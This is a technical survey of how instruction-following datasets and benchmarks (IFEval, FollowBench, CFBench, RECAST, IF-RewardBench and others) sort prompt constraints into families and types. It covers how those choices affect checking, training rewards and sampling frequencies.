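# Constraint Taxonomies in Instruction-Following Training Data

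## What a constraint taxonomy is

A constraint taxonomy is a dataset builder's division of constraints into named kinds, often on several levels. A constraint is a requirement on the response that the prompt states in addition to the task itself. People who use language models often include constraints, such as asking for a summary under 100 words, a reply in French, or an email that mentions the refund policy. Researchers call the ability to meet constraints while still doing the task "instruction following", and they have built benchmarks to measure it and datasets to train it. Many of these datasets are synthetic. A program or another language model adds thousands of constraints to existing prompts, so someone has to decide beforehand which kinds it will add.

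### One prompt taken apart

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that opens with a school algebra problem. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1-yuan price cut sells 25 more pots. The model has to find the cut that maximises daily profit. The prompt then adds four constraints: the response must contain the word "interview" at least 5 times, run to at least 972 words, include four given keywords, and highlight at least 6 sections in markdown.

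The task is the algebra problem, which would be the same without the constraints. The constraints have nothing to do with flowers because Pyatkin and colleagues make training prompts by drawing an instruction at random from a public dataset and appending constraints from a list. They use a table of known conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations.

All four constraints here match entries in IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced. Sorted by that list, they look like this:

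| Constraint | Family | Type | Template | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "interview" at least 5 times | keywords | keyword frequency | the word {word} should appear {N} times | "interview"; at least 5 |
| at least 972 words | length | number of words | answer with at least / around / at most {N} words | at least; 972 |
| four required keywords | keywords | included keywords | include keywords {list} | "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" |
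| at least 6 highlighted sections | format | highlighted sections | highlight at least {N} sections | 6 |

A family is a top-level kind of constraint, and a type is a kind within a family. A template is a fixed wording with blanks that produces constraints of one type, and a value is what fills a blank. In IFEval, types and templates almost coincide because each type has a single entry. But a taxonomy's builder could write ten templates for a word limit, or treat "at least N words" and "at most N words" as two types where IFEval has one.

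Checking a response also requires the constraint's values. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the record stored with an IFEval prompt that requests a blog post of at least 400 words. The record contains a relation, "at least", and a number of words, 400.

### Checking by code and by judgment

A short program can establish whether "interview" appears five times:

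```
function check_keyword_frequency(response, word, n):
    count = 0
    for each token in split_into_words(lowercase(response)):
        if token equals lowercase(word):
            count = count + 1
    if count >= n: return 1
    else: return 0
```

This is a code-checked constraint. Papers also call such constraints "hard", "verifiable" or "rule-based". Even a checker this small involves choices. The version above ignores capitalization and does not count "interviews".

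Other constraints, called judged constraints here ("soft" or "model-based" in many papers), need a reader to check them. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example prompt that mixes the two kinds. It requests a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships in which one section must use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the origins of the event. A program can count the word, while a language model judges the history by reading the text and answering a question such as "Does this section trace the championships back to their first official tournament? Answer yes or no." According to *LIFT*, InFoBench applies this method to a whole benchmark, breaking 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no requirements.

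Programs and judge models both make mistakes when checking constraints. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a program can fully verify very few constraints. If a prompt specifies the closing line of an email and the model puts that line in bold, a naive text match fails a response that most people would accept. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compares 19 checking programs with labels that people assigned without seeing the programs' results. Eighteen matched the labels exactly, though only after the researchers fixed a bug in one of them, and the nineteenth wrongly failed 3 of 15 responses. The samples were small, with between 15 and 31 responses per program. Judge models do worse, at least on the published figures. The one in *LIFT* reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and 1 is perfect agreement.

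*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison. For each of 444 instructions, it pairs a response that satisfies every constraint with one that breaks at least one. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used these pairs to test several ways of picking the better response. Where the worse response broke only code-checkable constraints, automatically written programs picked correctly in 60.6% of pairs and a reasoning model acting as judge in 31.5%. Where it broke only constraints of style or content, the programs picked correctly in 13.2% and the judge in 48.1%. (Figures below 50% presumably reflect ties counted as failures, since a checker that can't detect the difference gives both responses the same score.) The judge was especially poor at keyword and length constraints, which mostly require counting. Checking each constraint with the method that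 suits it gave 58.1% overall, well ahead of either method alone.

Those 444 pairs are called IFBench, and so is an unrelated benchmark from Pyatkin and colleagues. The pairs test reward models, which score responses written by other models. Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench tests the models that write the responses, using 300 prompts built on 58 new code-checked constraints. People now usually mean this benchmark when they say IFBench. According to Ai2 (2026), the institute behind it, the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis includes it in its Intelligence Index. The 444 pairs are better called Peng et al.'s reward benchmark, though *VERIF* itself calls them IFBench.

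Whether code or a judge model checks a constraint depends partly on the builder. *VERIF* (Peng et al.) checks only length, format and keywords by code and sends everything else to a judge, while IFEval also checks the language of the response by code. A constraint's subject is separate from the way it is checked, and *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives each of its 642 constraints one label for its family and another for how to check it. Recent training recipes use both kinds of check. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), programs check lengths, structural templates and keywords, while a judge model checks conditions such as a preference the user stated several turns earlier.

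### IFEval, the list others copied

Zhou and colleagues wanted a test that didn't need human raters, who are slow and expensive, or a judge model, whose errors would distort the scores. They wrote 25 constraint templates in 9 groups. Six templates concern format, such as bullet points, titles and JSON output. Keywords and length have four each, and letter case has three. Three groups have two each: opening and closing text, "detectable content" (a postscript, bracketed placeholders) and "combination" (repeating the prompt before answering, giving two responses). Language and punctuation have one each, and the punctuation template bans commas. The researchers chose templates they thought were either easy to verify or common in real applications, so the list reflects convenience as much as demand. They add that it is trivial to extend.

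The benchmark has 541 prompts. To make them, the researchers appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, and edited the results by hand. They included the rephrasing step because a high score might otherwise reflect familiarity with one wording.

IFEval reports four versions of accuracy, based on two distinctions. One is between prompt-level accuracy, the percentage of prompts for which the response satisfies every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy, the percentage of individual constraints satisfied. If a model obeys the only constraint in one prompt and two of the three constraints in another, its prompt-level accuracy is 50% and its instruction-level accuracy is 75%.

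Strict accuracy applies the checker to the response as written. Loose accuracy applies it to eight versions of the response and accepts the response if any version passes. The eight versions come from using or skipping each of three clean-up steps: removing the markdown asterisks, deleting the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), and deleting the last line. The bolded closing line mentioned above passes under loose accuracy. Some false passes also occur, since a response that exceeds a word limit may fit once its first line is deleted, so Zhou and colleagues treat loose accuracy as a complement to strict accuracy. In their 2023 tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% strict and 79.3% loose at prompt level, and 83.6% strict and 85.4% loose at instruction level.

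Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9% on IFEval, which leaves the test little room to measure improvement. Its constraints have also been used to make training data. For *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, the developers combined sampled instructions with constraints from IFEval's taxonomy to make 14,973 training prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote their 58 test constraints in reaction to this kind of practice, arguing that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25. Goldstein and colleagues object that both lists consist largely of lexical and formatting constraints.

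### What a builder decides by choosing a taxonomy

Adopting a list like this one settles four things about a dataset.

- What the generator produces. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, use 26 types in 9 categories. Their program fills in templates and appends between one and six constraints to each of 3,000 prompts. A kind of requirement with no template gets in only if a seed prompt happens to contain it.
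- How often each kind appears. A builder who draws evenly from IFEval's 25 templates will make 24% of constraints about format and 4% about language. Drawing evenly from its 9 groups gives each about 11%. Real datasets can be more lopsided. VerInstruct is the training set that accompanies *VERIF*, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports the code-checkable constraints extracted from about 5,000 of its prompts: 31% required some given text, 22% set a number of paragraphs and 2% set a number of sentences.
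- How to check each constraint. A builder who wants only programs in the loop has to leave out tone, accuracy and most of what a response is about.
- What a test can call new. Pyatkin and colleagues' 58 constraints are new relative to a particular list of training constraints. An unseen constraint may be new in its value, template, type, family or way of checking, and these are very different demands on a model. A limit of 15 sentences is unseen, in the weakest sense, for a model that trained only on limits between 20 and 40.

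### How constraints enter training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good responses to prompts. For constraint data, a person or, more often, a stronger model must first write responses that obey every constraint.

Preference training uses pairs of responses. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, without a separate reward model. Constraint checkers can supply the pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled responses from five models and, for 31,751 prompts, paired a response that satisfied all constraints with one that failed at least one.

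Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no stored responses. The model writes its own during training, and a checker's verdict on each is the reward. *Tulu 3* introduced the name. With several constraints in a prompt, a common reward is the share satisfied, which Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues write as

r = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

where n is the number of constraints and each c is 1 if the response satisfies that constraint and 0 if it does not.

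Most recent work pairs this reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If four responses to the flower-shop prompt satisfy 4, 3, 3 and 2 of its constraints, their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the average is 0.75, and the scores are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four had satisfied three constraints, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

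Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same prompts with GRPO and with DPO. GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. The gap was much smaller on their own benchmark, IFBench, where GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO scored 29.3%.

Variants of the reward change how much near misses or particular kinds of constraint count. *ScopeIF* (2026) adds partial credit for violated constraints, capped so that it never outweighs fully satisfying one more constraint. In *VERIF*, the reward depends directly on the taxonomy. Peng and colleagues give one point if the response satisfies all its code-checked constraints and one if it satisfies all its judged constraints, then average the two. In a prompt with four code-checked constraints and one judged constraint, the judged one controls half the reward. It would control a fifth if the reward were simply the share of constraints satisfied.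 Moving a single constraint from one category to the other therefore changes which constraints are rewarded most.

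## How the main schemes sort the same constraints

Benchmark builders disagree about which family a constraint belongs to. *IFEval*'s nine families cover only what Zhou and colleagues could check with a program, and later builders wanted to test more. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses five broad families that include style and the user's circumstances. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) also uses five, but only three of the names are the same. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has ten, based on constraints collected from real user requests and standard language tasks. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models across six languages, so it leaves out constraints specific to one language.

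All of these are tests, but two other schemes also produce training data. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides 7,906 training prompts and 1,200 test prompts, all with code-checked constraints. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a test and about 30,000 training examples that mix code-checked and judged constraints. Most recently, *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) merged several earlier schemes into one to test judge models.

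| Scheme | Used for | Families | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | test | keywords, language, length, detectable content, detectable format, combination, letter case, opening and closing, punctuation | 25 |
| FollowBench | test | content, situation, style, format, example | none named |
| InFoBench | test | content, linguistic, style, format, number | none named |
| CFBench | test (Chinese) | content, numerical, stylistic, format, linguistic, situation, example, inverse, contradictory, rule | 25 |
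| XIFBench | test (six languages) | content, style, situation, format, numerical | 21 or 23 |
| MulDimIF | training and test | content, format, language, length | 13 |
| RECAST | training and test | code-checked, judged | 9 and 10 |
| IF-RewardBench | test of judge models | numerical, format, content, linguistic, style, situation, action | 54 |

Zhang and colleagues also discuss ComplexBench, a test concerned mainly with how constraints combine, and credit it with only four types.

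### The types inside the families

Five of the schemes have type lists short enough to set side by side.

| Scheme | Types, by family |
|---|---|
| IFEval | Keywords: included keywords, keyword frequency, forbidden words, letter frequency. Language: response language. Length: paragraphs, words, sentences, paragraphs with a set first word. Detectable content: postscript, placeholders. Detectable format: bullet points, title, choice from given options, highlighted sections, multiple sections, JSON. Combination: repeated prompt, two responses. Letter case: all capitals, all lowercase, number of all-capital words. Opening and closing: closing phrase, quotation marks. Punctuation: no commas. |
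| CFBench | Content: lexical, element, semantic. Numerical: words, sentences, paragraphs, documents. Stylistic: tone and emotion, form and style, audience, authorial style. Format: fundamental, bespoke, specialized. Linguistic: pragmatic, syntactic, morphological, phonological. Situation: role, task-specific, complex context. Example, inverse, contradictory and rule: undivided. |
| XIFBench | Content: include, exclude, narrow the scope, expand the scope, connect, compare, analyse, give examples. Style: writing style, tone, emotion, rhetoric. Situation: setting, role, timeline, purpose. Format: output format, hierarchy, layout, template. Numerical: length, quantities, ranges. |
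| MulDimIF | Content: keywords, punctuation, identifiers. Format: XML, table, Markdown, JSON. Language: English, Chinese, other. Length: paragraphs, sentences, words. |
| RECAST | Code-checked: length, format, language, keyword, start with, end with, all uppercase, all lowercase, no commas. Judged: tone, emotion, style, factuality, helpfulness, example, background information, role playing, topic, situation. |

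The published lists have some irregularities. CFBench's total of 25 types counts each of its four undivided families as one type. Li and colleagues report 21 dimensions (their word for types) but list 23. RECAST's definitions of "start with" and "no commas" both describe numerical patterns, apparently because of a copying error, but the examples beside them make the intended meaning clear. Guo and colleagues publish templates for eight of their nine code-checked types, omitting language.

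Comparing the totals can mislead. *IFEval* and *CFBench* both have 25 types, but CFBench's lexical type covers several of IFEval's because it includes both the inclusion of a term and its exact placement. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) lists taxonomy sizes in a single column, with 25 for IFEval, 25 for CFBench and 5 for FollowBench, although the first two figures are numbers of types and the third is the number of families.

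### Seven constraints under four schemes

Suppose a shop asks a model to explain its refund policy for a help page. The text must be in French, have a formal tone, suit readers who have never shopped online, be at most 150 words long, contain the word "reçu" (receipt), state that refunds take up to 14 days, and be formatted as JSON. The placements below follow each scheme's definitions and examples. "Nearest" marks the cases where no definition clearly fits.

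| Constraint | IFEval | FollowBench | CFBench | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 150 words | length | format | numerical (words) | code-checked (length) |
| JSON | detectable format | format | format (fundamental) | code-checked (format) |
| the word "reçu" | keywords | content | content (lexical) | code-checked (keyword) |
| in French | language | format | linguistic (pragmatic) | code-checked (language) |
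| formal tone | no place | style | stylistic (tone and emotion) | judged (tone) |
| refunds take up to 14 days | no place | content | content (element) | judged (nearest: topic or factuality) |
| for first-time online shoppers | no place | nearest: situation | stylistic (audience) | judged (nearest: situation) |

IFEval covers only four of the seven constraints and puts each in a separate family. A builder limited to its list might approximate the required fact by requiring the keyword "14", but a response saying that refunds take at least 14 days would pass that check. Keywords and facts are hard to separate in other schemes too. RECAST's example of a keyword constraint requires the phrase "The Civil Rights Act of 1964".

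FollowBench has a category for all or nearly all of the constraints, and it merges more of them than the other schemes do. Jiang and colleagues define format constraints as rules about structure, language or presentation, so the word limit, the JSON requirement and the French requirement all count as format constraints. One of their format examples asks for a table and limits each explanation in it to 20 words.

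CFBench can also classify all seven constraints. It puts them in five families and uses types to separate those that share a family, so the keyword and the required fact are both content constraints but have different types. RECAST uses programs to check four of the constraints and a judge model to check the other three. Of those three, only the tone has an obvious type.

MulDimIF covers the same four constraints as IFEval and omits the same three. XIFBench covers a required fact or a formal tone but not the French or the word limit. Li and colleagues exclude word counts, capital letters and alliteration because these don't carry over from one language to another. They limit length in sentences or paragraphs instead.

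These differences affect the data when someone samples from a scheme. Output language gets an 11% share in an even draw across IFEval's families and a 25% share with MulDimIF's list. It would get at most 2.5% with CFBench, because it is only part of the pragmatic type, which is one of four types in one of ten families.

Ye and colleagues generate their data with a program that, roughly, picks a random family that the prompt does not yet contain and adds one or two constraints from it. Language accounts for 18% of the constraints in their training set, presumably because a prompt seldom has room for two constraints on the output language.

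The choice of scheme also changes what a test of unseen families would measure. If a researcher removed the format family from a training set to test whether the model could still obey format constraints, FollowBench's division would take out JSON, word limits and output language together. CFBench's division would leave word limits and output language in training, so the test would be much easier for a model that needs practice counting words.

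### One name, several meanings

Six of the eight schemes have a family called "content", and IFEval has "detectable content" (postscripts and placeholders). In MulDimIF, content means keywords, punctuation and identifiers, all of which a program can find without understanding the text. Jiang and colleagues use the word for conditions that shape the depth or scope of a response. Their example starts with a request for five films, then narrows it to Chinese films, and then to Chinese films released before 1990. In XIFBench, the content types include comparing two ideas and broadening the discussion.

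The meanings of "content" do overlap a little. Jiang and colleagues count required and forbidden keywords as content when they build prompts that mix families, and CFBench's content category includes a lexical type. But someone who trained a model on MulDimIF's content constraints and tested it on XIFBench's would be testing it on types it had never seen, even though both schemes call them content. Ye and colleagues report that models generally follow content constraints well, but this finding covers keywords, punctuation and identifiers, and is little evidence of whether models include the facts that users ask for.

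The label "language" has a similar problem. In MulDimIF it covers only the output language. Guo and colleagues also include letter case in their language type, but their list has separate types for "all uppercase" and "all lowercase", so an instruction to write in capitals fits two types. CFBench's linguistic family puts output language under the pragmatic type and lowercase under the morphological type. Qin and colleagues' linguistic family covers kinds of language, such as Victorian English or technical jargon.

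IFEval puts language and letter case in separate families, but the two overlap. Its templates for all-capital and all-lowercase responses also require the response to be in English. If a generator combined one of these templates with a requirement to respond in French, no response could satisfy the prompt, even though the constraints come from different families and the conflict isn't apparent from their names.

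"Example" has at least three meanings:

- In FollowBench and CFBench, an example constraint is a pattern the model must infer from sample questions and answers in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues make the task harder by adding samples that follow a different pattern.
- In RECAST, the response itself must contain examples, such as testimonies from friends and financial experts. XIFBench has a type with this meaning too, but files it under content.
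- In MulDimIF, "example" is a way of presenting constraints and does not belong to the families at all.

Schemes agree on what an audience constraint is but disagree about which category it belongs to. Qin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues treat it as style. *EIFBENCH* (2025), which sorts constraints into four families, places it under situation. XIFBench's annotation guide classifies the requirement that recommended books suit teenagers as content. A model's ability to write for children can therefore affect its "style" score in one benchmark but not in another.

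### What the families divide by

Much of this disagreement comes from sorting constraints by different principles. A family can group them by the property of the text they restrict, by how someone checks them, or by what the user is trying to achieve.

The most common approach is to sort constraints by a property visible in the response, such as length, letter case, output language or layout. Builders can list the properties and write a template for each, and developers can tell roughly what to train from a low score on a property such as length. However, a single phrase can restrict several properties at once. For example, one IFEval template sets the number of paragraphs and the first word of one of them. IFEval classes it as a length constraint, but it is also a keyword constraint.

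Verse forms are harder to classify. InFoBench treats writing a sonnet as a format constraint. CFBench's sample prompt asks for a summary as a quatrain with seven words per line, and CFBench labels this pragmatic, a type within its linguistic family. RECAST's example of a style constraint is a poem with an AABB rhyme scheme. IF-RewardBench classifies a 15-line poem as numerical and a demand that sentences rhyme as linguistic. Each choice is defensible, since a verse form can fix the number of lines, their length, the rhyme and the layout together.

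Qin and colleagues handle overlap between categories by allowing up to three labels for each requirement. They label the question of whether a response provides a critique of van Gogh's *Starry Night* as both content, because of the painting, and format, because a critique is a particular form of writing. These labels record the overlap, but a response that fails the question counts against both families, and a developer can't tell from the scores whether the content or the format caused the failure.

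Li and colleagues use a language model to assign each requirement the one family and one type that fit best. Two annotators checked the results for 60 instructions and found the family right for 94.8% of requirements and the type right for 94.0%. But many of the constraints came from a model that had been told to write constraints for those families, so these results do not show that requests written by users would sort as cleanly.

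At the top level, RECAST divides constraints by how they are checked. This is the most practical arrangement for reinforcement learning because the label determines which checker to run, but the label doesn't identify the subject of the constraint. The constraints that RECAST assigns to a judge include tone, factuality and role playing, which have little in common except that no short program can check them.

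The boundary between code-checked and judged constraints also depends on how a constraint is worded. Guo and colleagues list format only among the code-checked types, but their count of the most frequent judged types includes it. A program can check that ingredients appear as a bulleted list, but it can't easily check that the sections of a report follow a sensible order.

Some constraints need both kinds of check. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a prompt asks for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words but may not reliably find the titles. Another example asks for bold type on every adjective that expresses a feeling, which requires recognising the adjectives before checking the markup. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, combines the two methods when preparing data to train a judge model. A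 language model identifies the length constraints and extracts the relevant parts of the response, a script measures them, and another model uses the measurements to revise its verdict. A scheme with only a code-checked family and a judged family has no natural place for such constraints.

No scheme in the table sorts every constraint by the user's purpose, but the situation families come close. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a person asks how to be more productive while working from home, then mentions the pandemic and a small child. These details change which advice would be useful without specifying what to write, so Jiang and colleagues define situation constraints as guiding the answer implicitly. Li and colleagues go further and include a type for purpose, with the example of wanting to debunk myths about food safety.

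Families of this kind cover requirements that a list of text properties would miss, because people often describe their circumstances and leave the model to infer what the text needs. This also makes them hard to separate from other families, since one circumstance can affect many properties. Writing for a six-year-old, CFBench's example of an audience constraint, affects vocabulary, sentence length, tone and choice of facts. These constraints are also harder to check. Wen and colleagues found that judge models were less reliable on situation and style constraints than on more objective ones, which matters for RLVC and any other training that uses a judge's verdict as the reward.

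CFBench mixes sorting principles more than any other scheme here. Six of its families concern a property of the text or the user's situation. The inverse family groups prohibitions, such as a ban on political topics, which is also a constraint on content. The example family is defined by how the prompt conveys the requirement. The rule family covers procedures, such as adding 1 to every answer. The contradictory family covers conflicts between two constraints, as in a request for a quatrain with five characters per line that is also 1,000 words long.

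This makes CFBench good at drawing attention to requests that other schemes overlook. Zhang and colleagues say that contradictory requests are common in logs of real use. But the ten families overlap, so a builder who draws evenly from all of them will produce more prohibitions and contradictions than an even split suggests, because some constraints from the other families will also be prohibitions.

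Categories can also overlap when a scheme sorts by a single principle but defines its categories loosely. EIFBENCH lists tone and style under both content and style. CFBench includes tone in the semantic type of its content family, along with theme and perspective, and again in a stylistic type for tone and emotion. A broad content family also tends to collect constraints that fit nowhere else. In the easier half of InFoBench, for example, about two thirds of the constraints count as content.

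### How IF-RewardBench merged earlier schemes

Wen and colleagues wanted to cover as wide a range of constraints as they could, so they merged the categories of InFoBench, FollowBench, XIFBench and SysBench (which tests whether models obey a developer's standing instructions, called system messages) into 7 families and 54 types. They took their account of how constraints combine from ComplexBench and kept it separate from the families.

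The seven families are:

- Numerical: amounts, such as a maximum of 1,000 words or two different solutions.
- Format: presentation and structure, such as JSON or a special mark around every typo.
- Content: topics, entities and keywords, such as a ban on anecdotes.
- Linguistic: output language, grammar, vocabulary and rhetorical devices.
- Style: genre, emotion, tone and narrative perspective.
- Situation: a scenario or persona, such as Churchill near the end of the Second World War.
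- Action: behaviour or operations the model must carry out, such as refusing to answer questions about religion.

Several of the disagreements described above disappear. Length and format are now separate families, so the word limit in the refund example is no longer grouped with JSON. The French requirement goes under linguistic. FollowBench's example family is gone, because a format that the model must infer from samples now counts as format. The refund prompt's keyword and required fact both fall under content.

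Other disagreements remain after the merger. InFoBench and XIFBench already differed on audience, and none of the seven family definitions mentions it. The content family includes a requirement that the response move from a phenomenon to its cause and then to a solution, which looks at least as much like a structural constraint. The merged scheme classifies refusing questions about religion as an action, while CFBench classifies a ban on political topics as an inverse constraint.

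A more basic problem with the action family is that it can include the task itself. One of its examples is a request to outline the plot of a novel. If the user wants nothing else, that request is the task, whereas a constraint is supposed to be something added to the task. Including it may make sense in a test of judge models, which have to verify that a response did what the user asked. But a generator that appended it to a prompt as a constraint could give the model two tasks.

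Wen and colleagues used the scheme to generate some prompts by drawing two to five of the 54 types at random and having a language model add matching constraints to simple requests from a chat service. Only 100 of the 842 instructions in the finished test came from this process. Another 538 came from 14 existing benchmarks and 204 from real applications. For these, the scheme served mainly as a set of labels, and annotators marked every family that a constraint belonged to, so the larger scheme still relies on multiple labels where its families overlap.

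## How finely constraints are divided

MulDimIF has 13 types and Wen and colleagues' merged scheme has 54. Part of the difference is how much they cover, but builders also divide constraints to different levels of detail. A record from *if oracle sft*, a training dataset on Hugging Face, shows these levels. It contains a calculus problem about action sequences in a film series, with three constraints. One is stored as "length_constraints:number_sentences", with the values 24 and "less than".

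The model has to solve the problem in fewer than 24 sentences. The stored label gives the family, then the type, and the template is roughly "Your response should contain {relation} {N} sentences".

Guo and colleagues arrive at the same requirement differently in RECAST. They group all limits on the number of words or sentences under one type, length, which is checked by code. They then divide this type into rules, such as "approximate" and "below", and each rule has several templates.

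| Level | IFEval-style record | RECAST |
|---|---|---|
| Family | length | code-checked |
| Type | number of sentences | length |
| Rule | (none) | sentences, below a maximum |
| Template | Your response should contain {relation} {N} sentences | Use no more than {N} sentences |
| Values | less than, 24 | 23 |

RECAST has 25 templates for word limits alone, and the generator picks one at random to vary the wording. Some templates also differ in meaning. "Keep the answer under {N} words" and "No more than {N} words" fall under the same rule, but a response of exactly N words satisfies only the second, so a single checker for the rule will misjudge that response for one of the two templates. One template for approximate limits allows 20% either way, and the others in its group state no tolerance.

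### What a finer division buys

A builder can only adjust what the taxonomy separates. In the film record, the relation is a value, so a generator that fills it at random will produce "less than" and "at least" equally often. A builder who wants more upper limits has to set the odds for each relation or split the type in two. Reward weights also depend on these divisions. Pyatkin and colleagues define the reward as a sum over constraints, each with its own weight, so a builder could make some types count more than others if the taxonomy lists them separately.

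Writing out the divisions also exposes gaps. RECAST has rules for word counts that are approximate, below a limit, or within a range, and its rules for sentence counts also include exact numbers. Neither set has a plain minimum, so no template matches "at least 972 words" from the flower-shop prompt, although a range does imply a minimum. A list of types alone would not show this gap, because the entry would only be "length".

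Language models that generate constraints can leave gaps too. Guo and colleagues criticise earlier methods that had a model rewrite prompts, because the resulting constraints tended to be similar. A detailed list of constraint types is one remedy. For *IF-CRITIC*, Wen and colleagues listed 54 types in six families (format, content, behaviour, style, role and environment) before generating their training prompts, to make the constraints more diverse and complex. They don't report a comparison with constraints generated from the six family names alone.

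Finer labels help most clearly with diagnosis. Before constraint training, the Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues started from scored 25.5% on IFBench. The breakdown by group of constraints is much more informative:

| IFBench group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| count | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| whole benchmark | 25.5% | 44.6% |

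Training raised the "words" score by 41 points and the "count" score by about 8. But these groups are still coarse. "Words" has 13 types of constraint, ranging from easy ones, such as starting the response with a verb, to harder ones, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. A score of 48.1% could mean that the model does moderately well on all 13 types, or that it does very well on about half and poorly on the rest.

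Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues found similarly uneven results across their nine constraint families. GRPO and its variants brought scores for format, punctuation, length, and opening and closing text close to the maximum, but output language improved little. The researchers suggest that rewards correct a failure to comply more readily than they add knowledge, such as how to write in another language. They didn't test that explanation, and their models had only 2 and 3 billion parameters. FollowBench counts output language as format, so a single format score would have hidden the difference.

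### What it costs

Each new constraint type may need a new checker, though the amount of work varies. Separating "at least 24 sentences" from "at most 24 sentences" takes almost no extra work because both can share a sentence counter. Palindromes and syllable counts need their own programs, and each additional program can introduce bugs.

As a list of constraint types grows, the number of possible conflicts rises faster than the number of checkers. A list of n types has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, any of which might be impossible to satisfy together. IFEval's 25 types make 300 pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues train on those 25 plus 29 of their own, so their table of conflicts has to cover 1,431 pairs. A coarser list can sometimes use a simpler rule. If "all uppercase" and "all lowercase" are two values of one letter-case type, a limit of one constraint per type prevents them from being combined.

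*Instructions are all you need* (2025) trains models on prompts with one to five added constraints. It fixes the list of constraint types before generation, partly to prevent obvious conflicts, but the generating model treats the listed constraints as suggestions and can skip those that don't suit the prompt. The builder therefore doesn't have to check every pair in advance, but has less control over how often each type appears.

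A finer taxonomy also leaves fewer examples of each type in a fixed amount of data. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues have 3,000 training prompts, most with three to five constraints. Assuming an average of four, that makes 12,000 constraints, or about 460 for each of their 26 types. With 54 types, the same data would give each about 220. Whether this matters depends on how much the types have in common. A model that is learning to count sentences may well get better at counting paragraphs too, even if the two are classed as separate types.

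Pyatkin and colleagues trained models from Qwen2.5 with 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 examples per constraint and measured their accuracy on IFEval and IFBench. In their discussion, they draw no conclusion from the comparison. The experiment is also of limited use for deciding how finely to divide constraints. If the list of constraints stays the same, going from 10 examples each to 1,000 makes the dataset 100 times larger, so the amount of practice per type and the total amount of practice change together. A builder deciding whether to split types is instead working with a fixed total, so splitting leaves fewer examples for each type.

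Finer division also leaves fewer test examples of each type. IFBench spreads 58 types over 300 prompts with one or two constraints each, so an average type appears between 5 and 10 times. If a model's true success rate on a type is 50%, ten trials give a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a group with 100 trials. A test of this size can therefore show that a model fails completely on a single type, but it can't rank two decent models on that type.

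Smaller categories are also harder to tell apart. Two of the 29 training constraints in Pyatkin and colleagues' list require two paragraphs and differ only in the divider, which is a row of asterisks in one and a blank line in the other. Someone else could reasonably count them as one type with two values. But smaller categories don't necessarily lead to many more labelling errors. In Li and colleagues' check of XIFBench's labels, the labels for types were almost as accurate as those for families.

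### How the division sets the sampling weights

Dataset builders often draw constraint types at random from a list, so splitting a type into several makes its subject come up more often. RECAST has 19 types. "All uppercase" and "all lowercase" are separate types, while length is a single type that covers every kind of word and sentence limit. If each type were equally likely to be drawn, the two letter-case types would supply 2/19 of the constraints (10.5%), twice the share for length (1/19, or 5.3%).

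An alternative is to draw a family first and then a type within it. Suppose a taxonomy has K families and M types in all, and a given family has m types.

- Drawing types evenly gives each type 1/M and the family m/M.
- Drawing the family first gives the family 1/K and each of its types 1/(K × m).

A type becomes more common under the second method if its family has fewer types than average, that is, if m is less than M/K. In IFEval the average is 25/9, or about 2.8 types per family. The ban on commas, the only type in its family, rises from 4% of constraints to 11.1%, while JSON output, one of six format types, falls from 4% to 1.9%. The comma ban becomes six times as common as JSON output only because the list has six format types and one punctuation type.

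In RECAST the order of drawing hardly matters, because its two families are almost the same size. Changing the types matters a great deal:

| RECAST, as a hypothetical lottery | All uppercase or all lowercase | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 types, drawn evenly | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 19 types, family first | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| both letter-case types merged into "language" (17 types), drawn evenly | part of 5.9% | 5.9% |
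| length split into its 7 rules for words and sentences (25 types), drawn evenly | 8.0% | 28.0% |
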